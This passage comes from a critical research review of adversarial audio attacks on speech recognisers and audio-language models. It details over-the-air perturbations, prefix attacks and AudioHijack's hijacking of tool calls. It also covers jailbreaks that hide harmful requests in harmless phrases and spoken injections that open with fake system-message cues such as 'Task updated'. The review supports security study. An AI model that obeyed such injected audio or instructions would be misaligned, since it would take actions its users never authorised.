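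Newer detectors may also fail against attackers who know of them. Pizarro and colleagues compare transcripts computed in different number formats, and they report that combining this method with existing defences disrupts informed attackers. A similar defence for images, in which three networks of different numerical precision vote on the label, was one of the thirteen that Tramèr and colleagues defeated. They averaged the three outputs, ran an ordinary gradient attack, and reduced accuracy to 1.5%. The speech detector uses a single network, but an attacker could try optimising over all its formats in the same way.

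A louder perturbation also hinders the attacker only if someone might notice it. One at 18% of the recording's peak would be a serious handicap in a quiet room where the victim is listening. On a bad telephone line it might pass as ordinary noise, and if software processes an uploaded file that nobody plays, loudness doesn't matter. Some attacks, such as ConceptAttack, replace the recording outright, so there is no added signal to find.

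Feng and colleagues want future defences for audio-language models to be tested against attackers who adapt the audio itself, rather than on a fixed list of harmful requests, and want papers to report how easily filters detect each attack. For a speech service, the most useful addition would be how loud an informed attacker's changes to the audio must be to succeed when the detector is set to a false-alarm rate the service could tolerate. The area under the curve doesn't give this figure.

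## Attacks played through loudspeakers or into live speech

In nearly all the tests described so far, researchers gave the recogniser a file. To fool a laptop across a room, an attacker has to play the sound, which changes the signal before it reaches the laptop. Carlini and Wagner's 2018 examples produced their target phrases every time as files but failed when played through a loudspeaker. Researchers have since made attacks work over the air, but usually by giving up a feature of the original attack, such as its nearly inaudible perturbation or exact target sentence.

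### Between the loudspeaker and the model

Small loudspeakers reproduce very low and very high frequencies weakly, and microphones are more sensitive to some frequencies than others. The sound also reaches the microphone first directly and then as reflections off the desk, walls and ceiling. If we ignore the effects of the devices, the microphone receives background noise plus the attacked recording convolved with the room's impulse response, the pattern of echoes that AdvReverb imitated.

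Suppose a reflection off the desk travels 17 centimetres further than the direct sound. At 1,000 Hz one cycle is about 34 centimetres long, so the reflection arrives half a cycle late and partly cancels the direct sound. At 2,000 Hz it arrives a full cycle late and strengthens it. Moving the microphone a few centimetres changes which frequencies are strengthened and which are weakened. Recognisers tolerate these changes in ordinary speech because they are trained on varied recordings, but a perturbation often depends on a precise balance between its components, which the changes can disrupt.

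Echoes also smear the sound over time. A room's reverberation time is how long an echo takes to fall by 60 dB. With a reverberation time of 0.45 seconds, the impulse response has about 7,200 coefficients, and each moment of the perturbation spreads into the next 45 of Whisper's frames.

The attacker can't control exactly where the sound begins relative to the model's frames either. Whisper starts a new frame every 160 samples, and a perturbation may work at one alignment and fail at others. *An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples* (Ettenhofer, Schulze and Pizzi, 2023) credits a 2020 study by Dörr and colleagues with the remedy of shifting the audio by a random amount at each step of the search. A phone or meeting app may also suppress noise and compress the signal before the model receives it.

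### Optimising over simulated rooms

Most attackers account for the room's effect on the sound by using expectation over transformation. Yakura and Sakuma used it in 2018 in the loudspeaker attack that some of the detectors described earlier failed to catch. They applied a band-pass filter and a room's impulse response to each candidate, and added random noise, before computing the gradient. Their examples worked through a real loudspeaker, but according to Ettenhofer and colleagues, the method worked only for phrases of two or three words.

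Schönherr and colleagues followed in 2019 with Imperio, which simulates the room as a convolutional layer in front of the recogniser so that the gradient can be computed through the echo back to the audio samples. Ettenhofer and colleagues cite an office test by the same group in which the word error rate, measured against the attacker's sentence, was 74.0%, and note that the attack did better in larger rooms. Of the attacks they review, Metamorph (2020) had the longest range, with successes at up to 6 metres, even without a line of sight between loudspeaker and microphone.

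They tested the same perturbations in simulated rooms and in a real one, so their own study is a useful check on simulation. A neural network generated impulse responses from a room's dimensions, its sound absorption, and the positions of the loudspeaker and microphone. At every step, they made eight copies of the attacked recording, added noise, and gave each copy a different new room and a random time shift. They minimised the average loss over the copies plus a penalty on the size of δ.

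The attack was applied to 50 clips of read speech. In the physical test, each clip was played ten times in a small, quiet office, with the loudspeaker 50 centimetres from the microphone. The table gives the share of recordings transcribed exactly as "please open the door".

| Rooms used in the search | Simulated rooms | Real office |
|---|---|---|
| 32 fixed impulse responses | 14–18% | 0% |
| 128 fixed impulse responses | 46–48% | 0% |
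| New rooms at every step | 86% | 0% |
| New rooms, with reverberation times close to the office's | – | 8.4% |

More variety in the search helped greatly in simulation but not at all in the office. The word error rate in the office, across all four target phrases, was about 95% at 50 centimetres, 98% at 2 metres and 99% at 3 metres, although single words of the target were often recognised.

The last row slightly overstates the attack's success. Ettenhofer and colleagues tried several ranges of reverberation time, played the results in the office and kept the best range, 0.4 to 0.5 seconds, instead of measuring the office's reverberation time. An attacker could do this only with access to the victim's room. Two of the 50 clips worked on every play and account for nearly half the successes. Schönherr and colleagues, however, had found that fitting the simulated echo to the room made the attack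 worse, so it is unclear how much an attacker gains by knowing the room.

Ettenhofer and colleagues suspect that their simulation left out the effects of the loudspeaker and microphone. Comparison with other attacks supports this. Yakura and Sakuma's search included a band-pass filter as a crude model of both devices, whereas Ettenhofer and colleagues simulated only noise, echo and time shifts. A success rate from simulated rooms alone, such as the one Qin and colleagues reported for their robust attack, is weak evidence about real rooms.

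Making the attack robust also made the perturbations louder. The average signal-to-noise ratio was 22.7 dB for the ordinary attack and 15.6 dB for the robust one. In a listening test, 25 people described the original recordings as clean in 82% of their answers, compared with 14% for the ordinary attack and 2% for the robust one.

### Noise that carries a command

An attacker who doesn't need to hide the computed sound inside a recording can play it by itself. In *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World*, Sadasivan, Feizi and colleagues (2025) computed two- and four-second noises for Qwen2-Audio, an open audio-language model. Each noise was meant to make the model output "Hey Qwen", either alone or followed by an instruction to delete calendar events or send money. When the model received the noises as files, they succeeded in all ten trials for every combination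 of target, duration and loudness.

For the physical test, they played a four-second noise through the speaker of an HP Chromebook and recorded it on an iPhone 15. The attack never worked when they had optimised the noise without distortions. Rotating the noise in time and adding random noise during optimisation did not help. Success rose to 70% when they combined rotation with SpecAugment, which blanks out random frequency bands, and to 100% when they used all three distortions.

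They used no room simulation. Blanking out bands presumably forces the search to spread the command over many frequencies, so it survives when the loudspeaker or an echo weakens some of them. This fits the suspicion that frequency response was what the office test had lacked. However, the ten trials behind each percentage differ only in the random seed for the model's answer, not in the room or the phone's position, so they show that the attack can work but not how often it would.

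Sadasivan and colleagues then processed the "Hey Qwen" noise before giving it to the model. EnCodec, in the last two rows, is a neural network that compresses audio.

| Processing | Original file | Recording of the playback |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Sampling rate changed by 20% | 100% | 0% |
| Noise reduction at 75% | 100% | 100% |
| Noise reduction at 100% | 70% | 0% |
| EnCodec at 24 kilobits a second | 50% | 0% |
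| EnCodec at 12 or less | 0% | 0% |

Playback alone did not defeat the attack, but it seems to have left the attack little tolerance for further changes to the audio. The recorded version failed under changes that the original file could withstand. This matters because phones and meeting software often process sound in similar ways. But the search had not included any of these changes, and Sadasivan and colleagues expect an attacker who knew of them to get around them. Telling the model to ignore background noise made no difference to the targeted attack.

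Their untargeted attack adds one fixed noise to whatever the user says, chosen to push the output of the model's audio encoder as far as possible from its output for clean speech. When the audio was given to the model as a file, the louder version of the attack raised the word error rate, measured against the transcript of the clean clip, to 55%, compared with 21% for random noise at a similar level. For the over-the-air test, which used 25 speech clips, they report perplexity, which is higher when the model assigns a lower probability to its own answer. It averaged 14.1 with the attack and 3.0 with random noise. This suggests that the attack disrupted the model, but doesn't measure how many words were wrong.

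### A sound before the speech

A perturbation added to speech has to match words the attacker may not know. GhostPrefix, the attack by Liu and colleagues, avoids this by playing a short sound before the speech begins. If p is the sound and y the output the attacker wants, the search is:

minimise the average over many recordings x of ℓ(p followed by x, y)

The idea came from two 2024 attacks on Whisper, which Liu and colleagues describe. Raina and colleagues computed a 0.64-second sound that Whisper's decoder treats as the token that ends a transcript. Adding it to the start of a recording made Whisper return an empty transcript more than 97% of the time. Raina and Gales used a similar prefix to make Whisper translate speech instead of transcribing it. Both attacks worked only on digital files. The silencing prefix also seems fragile. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* found that it gave Whisper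 Small a word error rate of 99.5%, but a low-pass filter reduced this to 7.5%, close to the 6.5% for clean speech through the same filter. Since loudspeakers and microphones also weaken high frequencies, that version would probably have failed over the air.

Liu and colleagues pursue two targeted goals. The first is to insert a phrase such as "Next week's meeting is cancelled" at the start and leave the rest of the transcript correct. The desired output y is the phrase followed by the recogniser's own transcript of the clean speech, which penalises the search for changing later words. When the audio was supplied as a file, with a prefix of 1 to 1.5 seconds, this worked 97.6% of the time on average across 13 open models.

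The second goal is to replace the whole transcript. An encoder-decoder model bases each token on the earlier ones, so a prefix that controls the first few tokens can make the model write the attacker's sentence and then the end token, leaving the real speech untranscribed. Liu and colleagues achieved this in 93.4% of digital trials on eight such models, using prefixes of 1.75 to 3 seconds. They did not report it for CTC models, which predict each frame's character independently, so a prefix has little influence over later output.

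The attack works much less often with a shorter prefix. On Whisper Base, inserting a phrase succeeded 98.7% of the time with a one-second prefix, 45.5% with half a second and 0.2% with a quarter of a second.

For the physical tests, they trained new prefixes with impulse responses measured in 271 places, random filters, noise, and up to two seconds of silence before and after. They also kept each prefix similar in sound to a phone notification or a car horn, so that people might ignore it. The victim's device was a laptop in an office, a studio flat or a car, and a second device played recorded speech.

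| Place | Inserted phrase | Whole transcript |
|---|---|---|
| Office, 42 dB background | 91–95% | 90–97% |
| Flat, 60 dB | 84–92% | 85–92% |
| Parked car, engine off, 46 dB | 97–100% | 97% |
| Car at 40–50 mph, 66 dB | 77–83% | 73% |

The averages over all settings, including a car with its engine idling, were 91.5% for inserted phrases and 89.5% for whole transcripts. The first average covers three of the 13 models and the second covers two. Each indoor figure is based on 60 or 100 recordings made with only two speech clips. Indoors, the attacker's loudspeaker stood 20 centimetres from the laptop for inserted phrases and 10 centimetres for whole transcripts. At those distances, an attacker would need a device on the victim's desk or control of a speaker already there.

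Liu and colleagues describe the attack as needing no synchronisation, in the sense that the gap between prefix and speech varied freely, though the prefix still has to come first. In a further test, five people talked spontaneously near a laptop running Whisper Base, and the attacker played the sound as they began to speak or during natural pauses. The attack remained effective on voices and accents absent from its training data.

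Twenty listeners with headphones rated the prefixes less natural than real environmental recordings, giving them between 2.4 and 2.9 out of 5, compared with 4.1 for the recordings. The listeners didn't know that any clips were attacks, though, and someone in a busy office listens less closely than a person asked to rate sounds.

In one demonstration, an open-source voice assistant built on Whisper transcribed "Give me a wrong answer" before a question about the capital of the United States and answered Albuquerque. In another, a note-taking tool recorded that a meeting was cancelled. Zoom's transcription, running during the first demonstration, did not pick up the inserted phrase. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that the prefix is hard for people to notice, but it is stronger evidence of how recognisers differ. A prefix computed for one model had no visible effect on another, which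 seriously limits an attacker who doesn't know what software the victim runs.

### Resynthesised speech and replacement sounds

Two other attacks from 2026 change the entire sound. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* alters speech features and rebuilds the waveform with a vocoder. The goal is any wrong transcript, not a specific one. The physical test used 100 English utterances from three speakers, played through a loudspeaker to smartphones in one indoor setting. The word error rate was 78.23% for attacked speech but only 7.45% for clean speech, so the loudspeaker and room did little damage by themselves.

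The same attack had produced an error rate of 75.43% in digital tests on Whisper Small. The test material differed, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but playback apparently didn't weaken the attack. This is probably because the vocoder turns the altered features into something close to ordinary speech, which loudspeakers and microphones are built to carry. The search also penalises energy above 6,000 Hz, which small devices handle poorly. In a separate listening test, ten volunteers could not tell attacked clips from clean ones in 86% of pairs. But the attacker must have the recording beforehand and play the altered version in its place, so the method can't be used on live speech.

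ConceptAttack, described in *Concept-Based Adversarial Audio* (Torp, Niyigaba and Breuer, 2026), also does without the original recording. It targets systems that identify or describe environmental sounds, many of which reuse a public encoder from the CLAP family. These encoders place sounds and written descriptions in the same space, so a bark lies near the words "a dog barking". The attacker knows four public CLAP encoders and never queries the target system.

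Suppose an attacker wants a gunshot that a monitoring system will label as hammering. ConceptAttack fine-tunes an audio generator on gunshots and, at each step of generation, nudges the sound towards what the CLAP encoders associate with hammering. It generates ten candidates, keeps those that at least one of two unrelated audio models recognises as a gunshot with at least 90% confidence, and selects the strongest of these. The gunshot is newly generated, so there is no original to compare it to. The automatic check only approximates whether people would still recognise it as a gunshot.

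Torp and colleagues played the sounds through a small studio loudspeaker, outdoors in a noisy part of Hollywood and inside a car. The hardest target was Audio Flamingo 2, an audio-language model whose encoder shares no parameters with the four public encoders used to compute the attack. With an iPhone's built-in microphone, the model gave the attacker's chosen label 18% to 19% of the time. An ordinary perturbation computed on the same four encoders produced the chosen label 1.25% to 11.8% of the time.

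Even without an attack, Audio Flamingo 2 correctly labels only 40% to 49% of files from the two collections used. One collection has ten classes, so random guessing would produce the attacker's label about 10% of the time. Targeted success was also low when the model received the audio as a file, at 8.2% on one collection and 31.1% on the other, so poor transfer between encoders limits the attack more than playback over the air does. Torp and colleagues switched off the iPhone's AI processing, which may have helped the attack, given how full-strength noise reduction affected the Qwen2-Audio noise. They did not test speech recognition.

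### Distance, volume and number of rooms

The table compares the loudspeaker tests on speech models. It lists each attack's goal because results for attacks that aim for a chosen output are not comparable with results for attacks that aim for any wrong output.

| Attack | Goal | Places | Distance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ettenhofer and colleagues, echo matched | Exact phrase | 1 office | 50 cm | 8.4% success |
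| Sadasivan and colleagues | Chosen text | Not stated | Not stated | 100% success |
| Liu and colleagues | Inserted phrase | 2 rooms, 1 car | 20 cm indoors | 91.5% success |
| Liu and colleagues | Whole transcript | 2 rooms, 1 car | 10 cm indoors | 89.5% success |
| *Beyond Waveform Robustness* | Any wrong transcript | 1 indoor setting | Not stated | 78.23% word error rate |

GhostPrefix probably succeeded where the attack in the office failed partly because of distance, as well as method. Direct sound from a small loudspeaker weakens by about 6 dB each time the distance doubles, so it is 20 dB weaker at 2 metres than at 20 centimetres. The echo is about equally loud everywhere in the room, and at 2 metres it may be as loud as the direct sound. Turning up the volume doesn't fix this, because it raises the echo equally, and it also makes the sound more noticeable.

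None of these papers gives the playback volume in the room. Without it, readers cannot tell whether the attack was faint compared with the speech or drowned it out. The feature-vocoder study kept the volume fixed, so its clean and attacked recordings can be compared with each other but not with those from other studies.

### Speech that nobody has spoken yet

An attacker who wants to disrupt a live conversation can't compute a perturbation for words that haven't been spoken yet, and once they are spoken, they have already reached the recogniser. Playing a perturbation also covers the speech with noise, so the attacker can no longer hear it clearly. The attacker can instead compute a universal perturbation in advance and play it over everything, or try to predict the upcoming speech.

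In *Hearing the Unspoken*, Xie, Cullen and colleagues (2026) present Semantic Gambit, an attack that predicts the speaker's next words. The attacker listens for one to four seconds and transcribes what was said. The language model Llama 3 8B then continues the sentence by up to 15 tokens. A small neural network turns the sound, the transcript and the predicted words into a perturbation for a three-second stretch of the speech that follows. They trained this network to raise the CTC loss of wav2vec 2.0 on the correct transcript, so the attack is untargeted. All the tests were digital, with a signal-to-noise ratio of 20 dB.

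The best result came from listening for one second and attacking with no delay, which raised the word error rate from 2% on clean speech to 35.6%. An earlier live attack, Neural Voice Camouflage (2022), reached 12.2% in the same setting when Xie and colleagues rebuilt it for this recogniser.

Zero delay isn't available in practice, however. The whole process takes about 0.66 seconds, nearly all of it spent on the language model. With one second of listening, the error rate falls to 16.3% at a delay of half a second and 18.9% at one second. The following averages over all four listening times show how much each kind of information was worth:

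| What the attacker uses | No delay | 0.5 s | 1 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound, transcript and predicted words | 27.9% | 19.2% | 17.0% |
| Sound only | 15.6% | 17.1% | 14.2% |
| Nothing (universal perturbation) | 13.8% | 13.9% | 12.2% |
| Sound, transcript and actual upcoming words | 17.9% | 16.2% | 18.1% |
| The whole recording, with 40 gradient steps | 14.2% | 13.6% | 12.8% |

With a realistic delay, adding the text improves on the sound-only attack by only about two or three percentage points. Delay also has an erratic effect, since the sound-only attack does better with a half-second delay than with none. Gaps of a few points may be due to chance, because Xie and colleagues trained with a fixed random seed and their confidence intervals reflect differences between recordings, not between training runs.

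In the last row, an attacker with the entire recording and the model's gradients did worse than one that had to guess the upcoming audio. The fully informed attacker's search missed the best possible attack, because that attacker could have used any perturbation that Xie and colleagues' network produces, under the same limit on loudness. Xie and colleagues instead treat the fully informed attack as a ceiling and conclude that language makes up for the missing audio.

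The universal perturbation's results show this more clearly. In one setting, with three seconds of listening and a half-second delay, it reached 18.5%, against 12.7% for the gradient attack. A fixed sound that doesn't depend on what the person says should not beat an attack computed for the exact sentence. Forty steps is also very few compared with the thousands Carlini and Wagner allowed. In Olivier and Raj's tests, a longer search made wav2vec 2.0 output a chosen sentence every time with a much quieter perturbation, though that perturbation covered the whole clip.

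The loss may also be part of the problem, because the CTC loss can rise steeply when a few frames become very improbable, even if few more words are transcribed wrongly. A network trained on some 28,500 recordings may have learned changes that spoil many words, while a short search on one recording may raise the loss by spoiling only a few. A fairer baseline would run for more steps from several starting points, including the perturbation that Semantic Gambit produced.

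Predicting the next words may not be what helps the attack. When Xie and colleagues gave the network the actual next words, as transcribed by wav2vec 2.0, the best result with no delay was 23.5%, well below the 35.6% with guessed words. They conclude that having text helps the network even if the forecast is wrong. If so, the partial transcript of what the attacker has already heard might account for most of the benefit. Testing the network with that transcript and no forecast would settle this, but their comparison removes both at once.

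The attack's success also depends on the type of recogniser. Perturbations computed on wav2vec 2.0 raised the error rate of HuBERT, a similar CTC model, to as much as 19%, but left Whisper Small's error rate within about 1.5 percentage points of its normal 4%. Nobody has yet shown that the perturbations still work when played through a loudspeaker, which a live attack in a room would require.

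## Trials on audio-language models and commercial services

A false transcript does harm only when a person or program acts on it. Audio-language models can often take that action themselves, because many developers now give them tools such as web search, file downloads, a calendar and email. The model calls a tool by writing short structured text that names the tool and its settings, and the surrounding software carries out the call. If a recording can determine what the model writes, it can make the model send an email the user never asked for.

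Researchers had attacked simpler voice assistants for years before this. *Devil's Whisper* (USENIX Security, 2020) described a general method for physical attacks on commercial speech-recognition devices whose models the attackers could not inspect. *Investigating Vulnerabilities and Defenses Against Audio-Visual Attacks* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) lists several later attacks on closed commercial recognisers and an attack on a commercial wake-word detector. These attacks generally made a device miss its wake word or recognise a command it already supported. An attacker targeting an audio-language model can aim for any text the model can write.

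### How AudioHijack works

The most detailed study of this threat is AudioHijack, the 2026 attack by Chen and colleagues, in which an attacker tampers with audio that an assistant will process. The user might ask the assistant to summarise an online video or identify a piece of music. The attacker could also be a participant in an online meeting that the assistant is transcribing, or could post audio where an automated agent will download it. The attacker needs the parameters of the model or a closely related one, but can't see or change the user's question.

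Chen and colleagues optimised the recording to make the model begin its answer with a target y, such as "OK, download from" followed by a web address. Once the model has written this, it may carry on as if the user had requested the download. They also considered two other methods. One was to mix a spoken command into the recording, but a listener would hear it, and some models don't follow spoken instructions. The other was to make the recording's internal representation match that of a written instruction, which tends to be unstable because the models represent sound and text differently.

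The search combines three terms:

minimise (average over instructions c of ℓ(x′, c, y)) + α · ‖x′ − x_room‖ + β · max(κ − W, 0)

The first term is the loss on the target answer y when the user gives instruction c along with the altered recording x′. Averaging over 100 sample instructions helps the attack work with questions the attacker can't predict. For models with discrete audio tokens, the gradients come from the Gumbel-Softmax method described earlier.

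The second term keeps the result close to x_room, which is the original recording with the natural echo of a real room. As in AdvReverb, which has two authors in common with this paper, the attack adjusts the echo of each short piece of the recording rather than adding separate noise. Here the pieces last about 0.2 seconds. The attack also rescales the result to the original loudness, so the search can't succeed just by making the recording louder.

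The third term penalizes low attention to the recording. When the attack failed on an unfamiliar question, the model was usually attending to the user's words instead. W is the share of attention that goes to the recording while the model writes the target answer, averaged over all layers. Chen and colleagues set the minimum share, κ, at 0.015 and the penalty's weight, β, at 50. If W is 0.010, the penalty is 50 × 0.005, or 0.25, and it disappears once W reaches 0.015.

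They tested these parts separately on Voxtral Mini, a small open model from the French company Mistral. Recordings optimised for a single instruction produced the intended behaviour in 18% to 65% of trials with new instructions, depending on the goal. Training on many instructions raised this above 77% for every goal. The attention term added 11 to 33 percentage points to the single-instruction attack but 1 to 14 points to the many-instruction attack, so most of the improvement comes from training on varied instructions. Training on just 20 sample instructions gave at least 64% success.

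### Results on 13 open models

Chen and colleagues attacked 13 open models, most with 7 billion parameters or more. They used ten target answers from five categories: claiming to hear nothing, refusing the request, stating a falsehood, passing on a phishing link, and adopting a persona such as a pirate. They tested each 15-second altered recording with 100 instructions they had not used in the search.

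They report that the target answer appeared word for word in the output 89% to 95% of the time on average across the five categories. Three commercial language models judged that the attacked model showed the intended behaviour 84% to 94% of the time on average. The second rate is lower partly because some models, such as VITA-Audio and Llama-Omni, sometimes stated the attacker's falsehood and then contradicted it.

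The 13,000 trials covered only 130 combinations of model and target, each with one recording. They are good evidence that a recording keeps working when the question changes, but weaker evidence of how often an attacker would succeed with a new recording.

SpeechGPT was the exception, with behaviour rates of 15% to 42%. It represents sound with only 1,000 tokens, while the other two purely discrete models use more than 16,300 each. Chen and colleagues think the small vocabulary leaves the search too few options. This is plausible, but SpeechGPT also differs from the others in other ways, so the cause can't be established from this one model.

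Three of the models could use tools, and the table shows how often each carried out the unauthorised action. The attacker tried to make the model output either the structured text of the tool call or an ordinary sentence agreeing to the action.

| Action and form of the target | Ultravox v5 | Phi-4 Multimodal | Voxtral Mini | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web search, structured | 99% | 92% | 96% | 96% |
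| Web search, sentence | 100% | 91% | 91% | 94% |
| File download, structured | 100% | 83% | 95% | 93% |
| File download, sentence | 86% | 78% | 89% | 84% |
| Calendar sent by email, sentence | 95% | 83% | 59% | 79% |

The paper's headline range of 79% to 96% comes from this table. It is a range of averages over three models, not the spread across all 13, and SpeechGPT falls far below it.

An action counted as successful only if every step worked. In the calendar test, Voxtral Mini called the tools in 63% of trials. Of those calls, 97% had valid syntax, and 96% of the valid ones ran with the right name and arguments. Multiplying these rates gives an overall success rate of 59%. Most failures occurred at the first step, because Voxtral Mini often responded with a confirmation request before sending the email. A confirmation step is useful to defenders because it doesn't depend on detecting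 anything in the audio.

### Recording length and sound quality

AudioHijack works better when it can alter more audio. On Voxtral Mini, 7.5-second recordings produced the intended behaviour at least 63% of the time for every goal, and 10-second recordings did so at least 75% of the time. Shorter recordings lowered the success rate most for phishing links and tool calls, probably because a single wrong character can break them.

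Unaltered audio around the altered part, by contrast, makes the attack less likely to succeed. Chen and colleagues embedded a 15-second altered segment in longer clips to make Gemma 3n, the smallest of the 13 models, respond that it could not hear anything. The success rate was 97% in a one-minute clip, 76% in a five-minute clip and 58% in a ten-minute clip, presumably because the additional sound draws some of the model's attention away from the altered segment. Altering 30 seconds of the ten-minute clip raised the rate to 89%. Computing the 15-second alteration took 32 minutes for the shortest clip and 107 minutes for the longest, on two data-centre graphics cards.

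AudioHijack's signal-to-noise ratio averaged 29.3 dB for speech, 28.6 dB for other sounds and 30.1 dB for music. An ordinary additive attack with a penalty on the size of the added noise averaged 22.2 to 27.2 dB. The comparison favours AudioHijack because its reference recording already had natural echo, so that echo did not count as distortion.

Chen and colleagues call the attack imperceptible, but they tested no human listeners. They relied on computed measures, including a PESQ score of 3.16 for speech, again with the echoing version as the reference. In AdvReverb's listening test, described earlier, people had difficulty picking out such clips when the genuine ones also had echo. It seems safer to say that AudioHijack's recordings probably sound like ordinary recordings made in an echoing room.

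### Microsoft and Mistral services

Chen and colleagues then sent recordings to one commercial model hosted by Microsoft and two hosted by Mistral. They had computed the recordings on open models, without access to the services' internals.

| Attacker's goal | Microsoft, Phi-4 Multimodal | Mistral, Voxtral Mini | Mistral, Voxtral Small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim to hear nothing | 88% | 97% | 57% |
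| Refuse the request | 98% | 93% | 65% |
| State a falsehood | 83% | 55% | 37% |
| Pass on a phishing link | 67% | 52% | 14% |
| Adopt a persona | 53% | 71% | 55% |
| Misuse a tool | 58% | 65% | 41% |

The first two columns are close to a white-box test, because Chen and colleagues had open versions of both models. Voxtral Small is a harder test because it has the same audio encoder as Voxtral Mini but a different and much larger language model, and the success rate fell for every goal. Attacks aimed at producing a phishing link did worst, since the link has to be exactly right. Chen and colleagues say that attacks still transfer poorly between models, especially between different families. The results therefore apply to services built on published models, but are weak evidence about a service whose model has no open relative.

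These rates are also higher than an attacker should expect from a fresh attempt, because Chen and colleagues sent the service only cases that had already worked on the local model, 50 for each goal. The local Voxtral Mini carried out the action about 86% of the time, averaged over the five tool tests in the earlier table. If a case that fails locally never works on the service, the 65% in this table corresponds to about 56% of all attempts.

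Chen and colleagues sent the audio to the services as files through programming interfaces, without a loudspeaker or microphone, and supplied the tool definitions themselves. They leave tests on phones, smart speakers and complete products for future work. AI-Radar's *Voice AI Systems Under Attack* reports that the team also injected audio into a live voice chat, but the success rates in the paper come from files. The team told both companies about the problem. A Microsoft spokesperson expressed appreciation for the research, according to AI Nexus Daily's *Voice AI Systems Are Vulnerable to Hidden Audio Attacks* (2026), which reposts a report from the magazine IEEE Spectrum.

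### A harmless phrase that produces a harmful answer

WhisperInject, presented in *When Good Sounds Go Adversarial* (2025), is designed to make a model give dangerous information in response to a recording in which a person hears only "How's the weather today?" A safety filter that reads a transcript might find nothing to block, though the study did not test the recordings on separate speech recognisers.

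The attack has two stages. The first finds a target answer. It plays the model a spoken version of the harmful request, samples six answers at a time, and uses another language model to score how harmful they are. It then adjusts the audio to make the higher-scoring answers more likely, for up to 100 steps, and keeps the most harmful answer. The second stage uses audio that contains the harmless phrase, not the harmful request, and perturbs it until the model gives the target answer.

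Attacks succeeded much more often when they used an answer that the model itself had produced. On the small Qwen2.5-Omni model, 87.0% of attacks succeeded with such an answer and 65.2% with one written by an unrelated model. On Phi-4 Multimodal, the figures were 69.6% and 17.4%. The study did not control for answer length, which may account for part of the gap.

Averaged over five open models, the success rate was 46% to 75% on one set of 100 harmful requests and 71% to 81% on a set of 23. Each rate is a range because three automatic methods judged the same answers. The methods can disagree widely. On the larger set, the success rate against Phi-4 Multimodal was either 34% or 73%, depending on the method. A single success rate for this kind of attack is therefore hard to interpret unless the paper says who or what judged the answers.

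In a blind listening test, five people each heard 66 attacked clips and identified the harmless phrase every time. The test measured whether the phrase remained recognisable, and the study doesn't claim that the perturbation is inaudible. The attack could change each sample by up to 0.2, where 1 is the loudest possible sample. If the phrase peaks at 1, the limit is −14 dB, which is much louder than most perturbations described so far. The clips also used only two phrases, so listeners could learn what to expect.

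All the tests were digital and white-box. The perturbation often survived moderate noise and one common form of compression, but MP3 compression and a lower sampling rate weakened it considerably on the Qwen models.

### One perturbation for any recording

A service may combine a public audio encoder with a private language model. *Breaking Audio Large Language Models by Attacking Only the Encoder* (2025) tests whether the encoder alone gives an attacker enough to work with. The attacker synthesises the phrase that the model should "hear" and records the encoder's output for it. The search then looks for one perturbation δ that pushes the encoder's output for any recording x towards that output:

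minimise the average over recordings x and frames t of (1 − cosine similarity of encoder(x + δ) and encoder(target phrase) at frame t)

The cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction, so the loss reaches zero when every frame of the attacked recording matches the target phrase in direction. Leaving the language model out of the search halves the memory required and makes each step 3.7 times as fast.

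The study computed one perturbation per target phrase for Qwen2-Audio, whose encoder comes from Whisper, and tested each on 1,000 recordings from each of three collections. No sample could change by more than 0.02, a tenth of WhisperInject's limit. The model's transcript exactly matched "unlock the door" for 92.6% of recordings on average, and "I will delete your data" for 91.5%. For "Hey Qwen", the figure was 72.8%, counting alternative spellings of the name. Random noise at the same limit never produced any of the phrases.

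The study measured transcription and did not connect the model to a lock or test whether it would obey the phrase. It also tested only one model, so its argument that a perturbation could work on every product with the same encoder is untested. The Voxtral Small results suggest that some attacks still work when only the language model changes, but at a noticeably lower rate. However, Chen and colleagues optimised those recordings through a complete model, and an attack optimised without the language model might transfer better.

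### Instructions spoken without optimisation

Computing a perturbation takes skill, hardware and usually a copy of the model. Sometimes an attacker can just speak an instruction instead, which requires none of these. In *Piggybacking on Perception*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this on 11 audio-capable models, including closed ones from Google and OpenAI. They synthesised 200 pairs of instructions, one from the user and one from the attacker, and mixed the attacker's voice into the user's speech. The attacker's instruction began with a phrase that resembled a system message, such as "Task updated". They processed the audio to make this instruction easier to pick out, but used no gradients or information from inside the models.

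A separate language model judged from the agent's answers and simulated tool calls whether the agent had followed the attacker. Instructions in a foreign language succeeded 72.4% of the time on average and 90.5% on Gemini 3 Pro. Instructions in a dialect succeeded 56.2% of the time, sped-up ones 42.3% and whispered ones 5.8%. None of the ten methods was a plainly spoken command in the user's own language, so the study doesn't show how much the disguises lowered the success rate.

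More capable models were often easier to hijack. Gemini 3 Pro followed the attacker in 69.1% of trials across all ten methods, compared with 27.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. A model that can separate two overlapping voices and understand a foreign language can also understand attacks that rely on those abilities. Flash-Lite wasn't necessarily safer, because without any attack it carried out only 42% of the user's instructions, compared with 93% for Gemini 3 Pro.

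The user would often notice that something was wrong. The models completed the user's own task 76% of the time on average without an attack, but only 17% of the time with a foreign-language instruction mixed in.

Unlike the AudioHijack trials, this study included a physical test on a consumer product, the Doubao AI smartphone. Twenty volunteers from the researchers' laboratory talked to the phone while the researchers played attacks nearby. Ultrasonic commands, which people can't hear, succeeded about 60% of the time, and few volunteers noticed them. Playing these commands required a signal generator, an amplifier and a special loudspeaker. When commands were disguised with dialect or similar methods, volunteers could notice a voice without understanding what it said. In one demonstration, the phone texted the attacker a link to the user's live location.

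At half a metre, the average success rate in the physical tests fell from 69% when the source faced the device to 28% when it was at a right angle. Foreign-language instructions also worked in 10 of 12 single trials at 2 to 5 metres. Those trials are too few to estimate a success rate, but the range is much longer than the 10 or 20 centimetres in GhostPrefix's indoor tests.

Detectors that look for fragile perturbations would probably miss such attacks, because the attacker uses ordinary speech. Liu, Li and colleagues propose separating the voices in a recording and blocking a second speaker who seems to be giving instructions. The defense cut the success of foreign-language attacks from 72% to 29%, but it also raised false alarms on 35% of harmless instructions with background sound from an office meeting, where several people talk at once.

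### Persuasive voices

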